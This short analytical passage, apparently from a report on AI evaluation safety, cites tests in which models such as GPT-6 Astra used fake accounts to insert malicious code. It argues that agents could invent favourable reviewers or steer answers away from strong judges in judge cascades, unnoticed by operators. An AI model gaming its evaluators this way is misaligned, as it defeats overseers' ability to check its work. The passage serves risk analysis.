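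In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found similar problems in models from several companies, though they were most pronounced in Mythos 5. Gooding (2026), in *New AISI Report Details How GPT-6 Astra Turned CTF Challenges*, describes another AISI test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fake accounts to try to get malicious code into simulated projects. Agents can therefore already invent a favourable reviewer, and they could exploit an evaluation process that accepted reviewers without checking their identities.

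There is no publicly documented case of an AI system steering the choice of its own evaluator. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, especially in judge cascades. If an answer avoided the strong judge, the only record would be a confident verdict from the weaker one, and the operator would have no particular reason to recheck it.
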